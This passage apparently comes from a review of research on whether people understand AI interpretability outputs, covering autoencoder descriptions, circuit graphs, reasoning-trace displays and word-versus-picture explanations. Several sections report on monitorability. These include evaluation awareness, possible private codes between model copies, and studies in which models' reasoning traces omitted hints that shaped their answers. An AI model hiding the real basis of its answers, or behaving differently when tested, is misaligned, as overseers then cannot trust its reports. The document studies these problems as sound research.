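Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, even if it doesn't explain what the activation does. They imagine a text with two claims, that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose would barely change the score, even though the second claim is the one a human reader would remember.

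Reconstruction somewhat favours true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the texts, removing true claims about the input harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the trend was noisy, and removing a false claim did more harm if it was related to the subject, so a false claim can evidently help the reconstructor if it is roughly on topic.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the descriptions of activations written by one publicly released autoencoder's verbalizer. The reconstructor turned each description and a rival text into activations, to see which came closer to the original. The description came closer in all 320 comparisons with texts about other conversations. When compared with fluent texts that differed from it in a single false claim, it came closer only 60.2% of the time (standard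 error 6.7 percentage points), which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

In this experiment, the verbalizer's text counted as the true version, although that text may have contained invented details. The comparison also included no human readers, who could have checked the false claims against the conversation. But readers can't check claims about hidden motives that way, and they don't have the original activation to compare with the text.

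The two copies could also develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry meanings that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved, but the finished versions show little sign of such a code. Translating the text into French or shuffling its points made reconstruction only slightly worse, and Denamganaï likewise found that paraphrasing made little difference. The words seem to have roughly their usual meanings, so the main danger for readers is that a description will be clear but false.

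### Does the text "speak for itself"?

Anthropic introduced the method as one that "does speak for itself—literally", unlike earlier tools whose output trained researchers have to interpret carefully. The claim is fair in that people can read the output without first studying dozens of example texts or tracing arrows through a diagram, but they probably still need some expertise.

Readers may need background knowledge to interpret the texts on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of this awareness, but not a description of an Indian chemistry exam. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions that developers use to test AI models. A lay reader who didn't know this would probably take both texts to be about an exam, and might pick the wrong one as the sign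 of awareness. Even the researchers found it hard to write instructions that helped an AI grader tell such cases apart.

The format also makes these descriptions hard to read. A description usually has four or five dense fragments that mix quotations, guesses about the next words and terms such as "final token". The fragments can contradict each other, and nothing marks which claims are invented. Readers have to know that some kinds of claim are more reliable than others, much as they have to know what the colours in a heatmap mean.

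The published studies used few human readers. Two of the authors graded 186 texts for signs of evaluation awareness and agreed with their AI grader 97% of the time, which shows that people who know the method well can apply the same criteria as the grader. AI models graded most of the other texts in the original paper and in the later work by Bazzani and Mossing. Anyone can try a demonstration of the method on the website Neuronpedia, but there appears to be no published test of whether lay people understand what they read there.

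Such a test would need a comparison group that sees only the conversation, since many people could guess "rabbit" from a carrot and a line ending in "grab it". This problem has already appeared in AI-based tests. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, in which natural language autoencoders gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

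## Can lay people follow circuit graphs and reasoning traces once these are simplified?

Circuit graphs and reasoning traces cover a sequence of steps that leads to an answer, whereas a description of one activation covers a single moment in a model's computation. They therefore come closer to what most people mean by following someone's reasoning, but both can be too long or dense to read. Several teams have built software that shortens them, redraws them or adds explanatory text, and a few have tested the results on people, mostly students.

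### How researchers build a circuit graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the graph that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The researchers first train the replacement model's features to reproduce the output of the original model's neurons, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add the remaining errors back in for each prompt they study, so that the replacement's numbers match the original's exactly.

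Around a hundred features are active at each token. The graph has a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error and each likely output. The influence of one feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

Suppose "France" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Paris", while "say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. Their influences are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3. If an error node adds 0.5, "say Paris" receives 5.5 in total. It becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. As with the lender's credit score, the contributions add up exactly, but only because the researchers have frozen the parts of the model that don't work by simple addition, such as its attention patterns.

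Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections in a circuit graph. Software ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output, including indirect influence, and removes the weakest. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Further pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness on a scale where 1 means that the graph accounts for all the important inputs. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

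The rough labels on the nodes make the graph even harder to read. For example, Ameisen and colleagues grouped one feature under "Michael Jordan" even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Lindsey and colleagues built an interactive viewer for the graphs, but they warn that it takes some time to learn.

Researchers do further work by hand to produce the simple diagrams that most readers see. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them into one box because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. With a different prompt, the same features might belong in separate boxes.

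Annotating one graph fully can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group the features into boxes instead, at about 5 to 60 cents per graph. To compare these boxes with ones made by people, they gave a language model a description of each box and ten texts, and asked which five activated a feature in the box. The model scored about 82% for both kinds of box, compared with 50% for guessing. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, GPT-5 mini's boxes included the intermediate state or country 97 times. For arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the steps researchers already knew about. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling differently. Such tools make simplified graphs cheap to produce, but Patel and colleagues tested the descriptions on AI models rather than people.

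A simplified graph can also be easy to follow yet leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where 1945 was option B. The graph led from a feature for text that follows "(b)" to the output "B". A reader could understand every box and arrow without learning how the model picked out 1945, because that step depended on attention, which the method takes as given.

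### Adding written explanations

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make such displays accessible by putting AI-written text beside them. ELIA is a web application for studying OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. One page shows a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output. A second page places the prompt on a three-dimensional map of task types, such as naming a capital or translating into German. To make the map, the software averages the model's final-layer activations over five example prompts for each of 120 tasks, then compares a new prompt's activation with each average. A third page shows a circuit graph built from only 512 features per layer.

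For each display, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives a picture and a summary of the underlying data and writes an explanation. For the circuit graph of "The capital of France is", it writes that early layers pick out country-related terms, middle layers handle geographical references, and late layers combine this information into an answer.

ELIA also checks Qwen's explanations. Qwen lists the factual claims in each one, and software compares those about numbers and features with the data. Of 308 claims about circuit graphs, 297 passed. This result is reassuring about the numbers, but Qwen itself judges the broader claims, using fixed rules. In one example, it approved the claim that high activations suggest "a strong confidence in the model's output" because late layers generally combine information to produce an output. That doesn't follow, because a model can combine information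 and still produce a low-confidence answer.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. Each student used all three pages, rated them, and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The students found the heatmap hardest to use, with a median of 3 out of 5, while the map of task types got a median of 5 for clarity.

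Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI-written explanations helped bridge the knowledge gap between novices and experts. The study can't show this, because they report no group that used the displays without the explanations. The students may have found the answers in the text, worked them out from the pictures or known them already. They also often relied on the study's facilitator for context. In interviews, the main circuit graph came up as an example of a display that overwhelmed people.

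The scores are also too close to the maximum to compare the groups. The average novice missed less than half a question out of nine, so experts could not have scored much higher even if they understood the graphs far better.

Eidt and Feldhus also report that experience and score were not significantly correlated (ρ = 0.30, p = .23). But with 18 participants, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no correlation and also with a large advantage for experienced students. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 85 people. All 18 participants were studying computer science, so we can't infer from the results how a nurse or a judge would do.

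### Readable to people, useful to models

Unlike a circuit graph, a reasoning trace is already in ordinary language, but it may still need simplifying. Developers train models to write traces that lead to correct answers, and such traces may not be easy to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, directly compared the goals of correct answers and readable traces, using questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. Each question came with a list of relevant facts.

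The researchers prepared four kinds of text for these questions. The first was the raw trace of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, a summary of that trace in under 100 words and an after-the-fact explanation of the answer. The fourth was a correct line of reasoning that a simple program assembled from the listed facts. A hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

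| Text | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation after the fact | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Reasoning assembled by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The researchers also trained four small language models to imitate each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on raw traces, which people had rated lowest. The program's reasoning, which people found easiest to follow, was among the least useful for training. So a developer who selects traces only for how well they train a model can't count on those traces being readable.

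These ratings measure perceived understanding, since nobody checked whether the participants had understood. The questions meant to measure faithfulness asked whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the listed facts, which doesn't show whether the text matched the model's computation. The best-rated text didn't come from a language model. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that developers write separate explanations for users instead of expecting one text to serve both purposes. These would probably be easier to read, but someone would still have to check that they described the model accurately.

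### Turning a trace into a diagram

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) organised the reasoning trace rather than replacing it. Its software, ReTrace, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. It shows the phases either as coloured blocks or along a timeline. Each phase has a one-sentence summary, and readers can click through to the original text.

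Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering, used the plain trace and both diagrams, with a different problem each time. They summarised the model's strategy, and two researchers graded the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which display each was based on. The median grade was 1.5 with either diagram and 1.0 with plain text. The diagrams may have helped simply because participants could rephrase the AI-written summaries on the screen without following the trace.

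The diagrams did reduce effort. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the median was 20.5 for plain text, 15 for the timeline and 12.5 for the blocks, though only the blocks were significantly better than text. People took about the same time with all three displays. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the diagrams.

Participants estimated what percentage of the trace the model had spent checking its work. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with either diagram. This result is the most striking but the least informative, because both diagrams displayed the percentage and participants only had to find and copy it.

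People were no better at judging whether the model's answer was right. They judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. As with ELIA, the scores left almost no room for improvement. One problem asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, a question most adults can answer without reading a trace.

The diagrams seemed to show how much of the traces was checking, which is hard to see in a long text. Checking took up 65% of the steps for the clips problem and 88% for a question about a historical passage. This surprised some participants. One noticed that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. But when asked to identify when the model became confident, only 8 people succeeded with the timeline, compared with 11 with plain text and 13 with the blocks.

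### Finding mistakes in a trace

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that marks faulty steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. This could save readers a lot of work if the software identifies the errors correctly. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had people find the errors themselves.

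In one study, 125 undergraduates read ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. The first was plain text. The second showed one step at a time with important numbers highlighted, the third looked like lines of computer code, and the fourth was a diagram in which arrows connected quantities to the results calculated from them. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, which step was wrong.

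| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group did. An interface that just made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. Identifying the faulty step is a better test because the solutions had four to seven steps, so someone guessing would have been right at most a quarter of the time. On this measure the diagram beat plain text by 19 percentage points, a large gain.

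Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic and p-value for judging solutions, finding faulty steps and time taken, so at least two of the three results are almost certainly mistakes. In their separate comparisons, students still did better with each new format than with plain text on the first two measures, but not on time. The three new formats did not differ significantly in how accurately students judged the solutions, so it isn't clear that a diagram is better than highlighted steps. All three also included a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity, either of which could have produced much of the improvement.

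The errors were mistakes that a dataset's creators had deliberately inserted into worked solutions, such as a wrong unit or a missing step, rather than errors in a model's own reasoning. The experiment shows that a good layout helps people check a written argument, at least when they already know the mathematics. This is useful to a student who wants to know whether a chatbot's solution is right. The experiment doesn't test whether people can tell how a model reached its answer.

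### When the trace leaves out the reason

A trace can be clear and correct at every step and still omit what determined the answer, and a diagram of that trace will omit it too, however well designed. The most direct evidence comes from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured option C. If a model switched to option C when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced its answer, and a faithful trace should have mentioned it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint were not shorter, and they usually gave an ordinary-looking argument for the chosen option. However, the hints were artificial, and the models could use them without writing anything down. Traces may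 be more informative about problems that a model can't solve without intermediate steps.

Readers may also misjudge the importance of sentences in the trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one earlier sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, then had the model rewrite the next sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as influential if the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. Eighty university graduates then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options in each of 50 questions. As a hint, they saw what the model wrote without the influential sentence.

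Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did no better than the others, nor did those already familiar with reasoning traces. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

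One example shows why the task was so hard. The problem was to calculate how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was that this sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though an obvious guess is the earlier sentence that repeated the figures from the problem. Deleting the figures probably made little difference because the model could still read them in the problem, whereas deleting the remark about breaking things down changed what the model wrote afterwards.

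This makes the result less damning. A sentence can change the wording or order of what follows without affecting the final answer, and it was reasonable for participants to look for the logic of the argument. The test also covered only school maths problems and two models. Still, people often read a trace as a record of which thought led to which, and Levy and colleagues' participants could barely recover those connections even with the full text, a hint and a bonus for doing well. On Qwen's traces they scored 20.9%, below chance, which suggests that they were choosing the sentences that seemed most relevant over the ones that had influenced the model.

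## Are words better than pictures, and are both better than either?

ELIA put AI-written text beside its diagrams, and the diagrams that helped students find errors in maths solutions also contained a lot of text. Neither experiment separated the effect of the words from that of the pictures. Other researchers have compared the two directly, but most asked which format people liked or trusted, and only a few tested which one people understood.

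### What psychology predicts

In 1971 the psychologist Allan Paivio proposed dual coding theory, which holds that people store words and images in two separate but connected memory systems. Someone who has read how a pump works and seen a drawing of it has two ways to remember it. If each had a 50% chance of working, independently of the other, at least one would work 75% of the time.

Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist, developed this idea into a theory of multimedia learning. It assumes that people process words and pictures through separate channels, that each channel can handle only a little at once, and that understanding comes from connecting the two. In a typical experiment, students learned how a bicycle pump works from words alone or from words with drawings. They then answered questions the lesson hadn't covered, such as why a pump might produce no air when someone works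 the handle. In 2009 Mayer counted 11 such comparisons, and students given both words and pictures did better in all of them. The median advantage was 1.39 standard deviations, so the average student with both would have outscored about 92% of those with words alone.

The theory also predicts when combining words and pictures will fail. If the words are far from the part of the picture they describe, readers use up their attention matching the two. Repetition and interesting but irrelevant details also get in the way. In 1991 Paul Chandler and John Sweller reported that students learned more from a clear diagram of blood flow through the heart than from the same diagram with text that repeated it. Spoken words often work better than printed ones because people can listen while they look at the picture. The benefits tend to shrink, or even reverse, for people who already know the subject.

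AI explanations differ from the materials Mayer studied. Mayer usually added pictures to words, while AI developers usually start with a picture and add words, nearly always printed ones. In 1990 Mayer and Joan Gallini also found that drawings of brakes and pumps helped beginners when they showed both the parts and what each part did at each step, but drawings that only labelled the parts helped little. A heatmap is closer to the second kind, since it marks a place without showing what happens there. Mayer's results are therefore a reason to test words and pictures together in AI explanations, but they can't replace such a test.

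### Four groups and questions with right answers

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete comparison. A Bayesian network is a diagram with boxes for facts and arrows for influence, which software can use to calculate exact probabilities. It is much simpler than a neural network, and the researchers could explain it faithfully because they knew every number in it.

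One of their networks was about a made-up skin condition. Learning that someone had used a certain sunscreen raised the probability of the condition by 28 percentage points. An indirect route added 32 points, because people who use the sunscreen have probably visited a beach that can cause the condition, and the direct route lowered the probability by 4 points. The written explanation described the two routes with phrases such as "greatly increases" and "slightly reduces". The visual explanation gave almost the same information by colouring each arrow according to the size of its effect and animating the routes one after the other.

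After a tutorial, 124 people in Britain, most with little or no experience of such networks, saw a network with the words, the pictures, both or neither. Compared with the network alone, all three kinds of explanation raised the proportion of correct answers by 21 to 51 percentage points on questions about how much a fact mattered, which route its influence took and how two facts interacted.

People who saw both formats did best on all three kinds of question, but with only about 31 people per group, most of their advantages over a single format could have been chance. Nyberg and colleagues report two significant advantages in eight comparisons. On questions about how much a fact mattered, both formats together beat pictures alone (p = .007). The odds of a correct answer were 2.4 times as high, which would raise someone from 70% correct to 85%. On questions about routes, both formats together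 beat words alone by a similar margin. Nyberg and colleagues call this result significant too, but the p-value in their table is .075, above the usual threshold of .05.

Words alone and pictures alone did not differ significantly. This was a good result for the pictures because the questions used the same phrases as the written explanation. People who had read it could look for a match, while people with pictures had to translate a shade of green into a phrase. The picture group had also done worse than the group with no explanation on a test of spatial reasoning.

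None of the explanations significantly improved performance on the questions that came closest to forward simulation. These asked about something the explanation hadn't covered, such as how the probability would change if people also learned that the patient had eaten an ice cream that visitors to the beach tend to buy. With only three such questions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, people who could report a route correctly in either format had trouble using it to reach a new conclusion.

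### Liking a format and understanding it

In 2021 Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert reported that lay users preferred visual explanations of a model's predictions to written ones, but understood the visual ones significantly less well. When the researchers combined the two, lay users understood the result better than the pictures alone. This supports adding words to a picture, but it's weaker evidence for adding a picture to words, since the improvement may have come mostly from the text.

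In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a later experiment, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested a hybrid of pictures and text with 262 people who had recently had chronic pain. People used an app to record a flare-up and how they reacted to it. The app might recommend a mindfulness exercise to someone who had felt frightened. A picture showed all the themes in that person's answers and highlighted the ones behind the recommendation, while a short text explained that negative emotions make pain feel worse. The picture and text complemented each other, as Mayer's theory recommends.

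Each participant first used a version with only words or only pictures, then a version with both. Among those who started with pictures, 84% preferred the combined version, compared with 74% of those who started with text. Some people hadn't recognised the picture as an explanation and took it for a summary of their own answers. Others found the text dull or hard to scan, and a few found the combination too much to take in.

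Participants always used the hybrid second, so some of its popularity may have come from practice with the app. They did not rate it significantly higher for trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant gain in usefulness, but this is hard to believe given their other figures. On a 100-point scale, people who enjoy effortful thinking rated the hybrid 3.9 points less useful than the single format, and people who don't enjoy it rated the hybrid only 1.6 points more useful. Those two groups made up about nine-tenths of the sample. The researchers didn't measure understanding, and acknowledge that lay users can misunderstand a system without realising it.

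*Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) compared picture and text explanations in a system that recommends videos and articles on concepts a student has marked as not understood. Fifty-four people used both versions, one with coloured bands, a word cloud and bar charts, and the other with the same similarity scores presented in sentences. Forty-six preferred the pictures, often because they were quick to take in. Average trust was 5.64 out of 7 with pictures and 5.28 with text, and average satisfaction was 4.21 and 4.01 out of 5. Ratings of how transparent the system seemed and how much control people felt they had did not differ significantly.

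Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that the pictures produced more "appropriate trust", meaning people rely on a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers only asked people how much they trusted the system and didn't compare their answers with the quality of its recommendations. The text was also at a disadvantage. The coloured bands were visible immediately, but users had to press a button to see the scores in the written version, and the detailed text was a long list of percentages.

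*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) compared much shorter sentences with a SHAP bar chart and a graph in which lines connected books that had readers in common. One sentence said that the system had recommended the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* because it was similar to three books the person had read. All 66 participants saw all three types of explanation. The graph was the most popular, with 29 participants ranking it first, and more than half ranked the SHAP chart last.

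The sentence nevertheless scored significantly higher than the graph on what Delarue and colleagues call objective understanding (p = .046). They present this as a conflict between what people like and what works. However, they calculated the score from how strongly people agreed with three statements, one of which was that the system had recommended the book because it resembled the person's earlier choices. People who saw the sentence had just read this, while the graph emphasised shared readers, which might suggest a different reason. The score therefore partly measures whether people repeated the explanation they had seen, and the study did not independently check whether they understood the recommender.

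The graph's popularity is also hard to interpret, because only 11 of the participants counted as non-experts. In earlier interviews with 12 people, the researchers noticed that non-experts tended to ignore the links in a similar graph and judge the recommendation by the author or genre. People can evidently like a graph without using the links that explain the recommendation.

### An explanation with the answer in it

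Patients and doctors might see the explanations in Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They concern QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a person's risk of cancer from symptoms and other information. The researchers tested 94 lay people and 69 medical students with fictional patients, using two kinds of attribution. One was SHAP, shown as a bar chart. The other was a simpler method that changes one input feature to a healthy value and records how much the predicted risk falls:

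attribution of feature *i* = predicted risk − predicted risk with *i* at its healthy value.

Half of the participants in each study saw the simpler attributions as a bar chart and half saw them as a list of sentences.

One patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, it would have been about 1.1%, so that symptom received an attribution of 30.8 percentage points. Her age received 28.7 and indigestion 22.1. The six attributions shown add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because the risk factors amplify each other and removing any one of them removes much of the risk. A sentence stating that indigestion "increased this risk by 22.111%" looks easy to understand, but many readers would probably take the number for indigestion's share of the total.

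Lay people felt they understood the sentences better than the chart with the same information, by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = .03). Medical students did not, and neither group trusted one format significantly more than the other.

To test comprehension, Rago and colleagues asked participants which of four descriptions correctly explained the percentages. Their results correspond to about 32% of lay people choosing correctly for SHAP and 24% for the simpler method. Among medical students, about 24% chose correctly for SHAP and 39% for the simpler method. Guessing would give 25%, and only the 39% result was reliably better than that. Most participants could still name the most important feature, so they had read the explanation well enough to find the largest number.

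The researchers combined the results for charts and sentences when they analysed this test, so it doesn't show which format people understood better. It does show that a caption may achieve little. Every chart and list came with instructions, and those for the simpler method defined a percentage as the change in risk if that feature took its healthy value. The correct answer on the next page was almost the same sentence. People who answered incorrectly may not have read the instructions, may have forgotten them, or may have found the four options too similar. Mayer's theory depends on people connecting words with pictures, and putting both on the screen did not ensure that they did so.

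### When the advice or the explanation is wrong

Comprehension tests are based on the assumption that the explanation is worth understanding. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the explanation may be wrong. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but didn't specialize in them. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with the help of an AI that suggested findings such as pneumonia. The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for the other 20.

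The text came from a model trained on radiologists' reports, so it resembled a colleague's notes, with details such as the location and severity of a finding. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, but not how faithful the explanation was to the model.

Across all cases, the format made no significant difference to how often people were right. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both formats and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people with text alone were about 6 points more accurate than those with heatmaps or both formats. This is probably because text alone made people more inclined to agree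 with the AI. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions.

The most harmful combination was wrong advice with a relatively accurate written explanation. For example, the text might correctly describe a shadow in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In such cases, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

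Adding a heatmap to the text helped most when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In these cases, people were 7.1 points more accurate with both formats than with text alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. They were also more accurate than with no explanation, by 6.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 4.3 according to another.

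A plausible reason is that doctors can compare the two formats. If the text mentions fluid at the base of the left lung and the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, at least one must be wrong. But comparing them helps only if the heatmap looks wrong when the advice is wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for mistaken findings usually look as sensible as those for correct ones. When the explanation and advice did not match, both formats together appeared to make people about 4 points less accurate than no explanation, though this result was not quite significant (p = .06). A doctor can't tell in advance whether the explanation and advice match, so the benefit in matching cases isn't a general advantage.

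The participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to these results. On average they ranked text first, the two combined a close second, no explanation third and heatmaps alone last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made all four models equally accurate. With the course recommender, by contrast, people trusted pictures more. A few coloured bands beside a video title are easier to use than a blurred patch on an X-ray, and a radiologist's sentence is easier to use than a list of percentages, so these experiments compare particular designs at least as much as they compare words and pictures in general.

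### Asking a language model to write the words

Radiologists' reports are expensive, but a language model can write a paragraph about any chart. Truss and colleagues tested such paragraphs with seven pictures explaining AI predictions, including a LIME chart about heart attacks, a SHAP chart about factory quality and a heatmap of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol received each picture and some background, then wrote what the AI was for, how to read the picture, what it showed in this case and why that was useful. All 128 participants saw each picture with and without the text, in a random order. Each time, they rated one statement about understanding how the AI worked and another about trusting its prediction, both from 1 to 5.

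The text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for every picture, most for the circuit-board heatmap (by 0.53) and least for a biography with the influential words highlighted (by 0.19). Only 75 people passed both attention checks and said they had answered honestly, but their gains were similar.

These results are ratings, and no question in the experiment had a right answer. The text may have helped people read the charts, or it may just have made the charts seem less mysterious. Truss and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. A third group given an equally long but uninformative text would have helped to distinguish between them.

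The time people spent on each page is a reason for doubt. The text for the circuit board was about 200 words long, which takes most adults most of a minute to read, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could have been chance. Unless they spent many minutes on each page, they must have skimmed the text or looked less at the picture. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people, used text by GPT-4o, a much older model, and produced gains of 0.43 in perceived understanding and 0.30 in trust. The samples were different, but there is no sign that better writing led to higher ratings.

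Some of the text also promoted the tool it described. The researchers had told the model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the circuit-board text ended with figures from the experiment by Senoner and colleagues on how much heatmaps had helped factory inspectors. People who read those figures had a reason to trust the prediction more, even if they learned nothing about how it was made.

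The sample was also unusual. Participants came from a general survey website, but 59% said they used explainable-AI tools at least once a week. Some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots, but if the figure is accurate, the participants were far from typical lay people. Ratings rose more among those who used such tools less often, so a more typical sample might have shown a bigger increase.

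Other systems replace the chart with a written explanation. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes Explingo, which uses one language model to turn SHAP values into a paragraph and another to grade the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Users write three to five sample paragraphs, and the first model imitates their style. The developers found that the more instructions they gave about style, the more errors appeared in the text. The grader also sometimes marked accurate paragraphs as wrong if the samples contained comparisons such as "larger".

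Users in this project wrote paragraphs for nine datasets so that the developers could check how well the software imitated them, but MIT News reports no test of whether readers understood the results. Such a test matters because readers could misinterpret sentences like the article's sample, in which a second floor increases a house's predicted price by $16,000. A homeowner could take this as the amount that building a second floor would add. But like the lender's contribution for loans, the number depends on the comparison group, and it would shrink if most houses in that group had a second floor. The sentence therefore suggests a specific and possibly wrong meaning for a number that a bar labelled "+16,000" would leave unexplained.

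XAIstories also turns SHAP values into stories, and does the same for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. According to Truss and colleagues, its evaluation covered, among other things, how convincing the stories were, how likely people were to use them, and speed, but not perceived understanding or trust.

### The results by measure

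The table shows which format did better on each measure. Preference entries show what most people chose or ranked highest. All other differences are statistically significant unless noted.

| Measure | Words or pictures? | Both or only one? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Pictures (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert; Ul Ain and colleagues; Delarue and colleagues). Words (Kayser and colleagues) | Both (Szymanski and colleagues). Words slightly ahead of both (Kayser and colleagues) |
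| Perceived understanding | Words for lay people, no difference for medical students (Rago and colleagues). No difference (Delarue and colleagues) | Both ahead of pictures (Truss and colleagues) |
| Trust | Pictures (Ul Ain and colleagues). No difference (Rago and colleagues) | Both ahead of pictures (Truss and colleagues). No difference (Szymanski and colleagues) |
| Comprehension | Words (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert). No difference (Nyberg and colleagues) | Both ahead of pictures (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert). Both ahead in one or two of eight comparisons (Nyberg and colleagues) |
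| Correct diagnoses | No difference overall, pictures when the advice was wrong (Kayser and colleagues) | No difference overall, both ahead of words when the advice was wrong (Kayser and colleagues) |

Pictures do well in the first row but never do best on comprehension. The conflict is clearest in the 2021 experiment, where the same lay users preferred pictures but understood them less well. The clinicians liked text, but it misled them. A developer who chose a format by asking users which they preferred would therefore have picked the less effective one in both cases.

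The case for using both words and pictures is stronger, but still modest. The combination did at least as well as either format alone in every comprehension comparison by Nyberg and colleagues. Among the clinicians, it also avoided the extra errors that text alone caused when the advice was wrong. Combining them probably works best when each supplies something the other lacks, as in the pain app.

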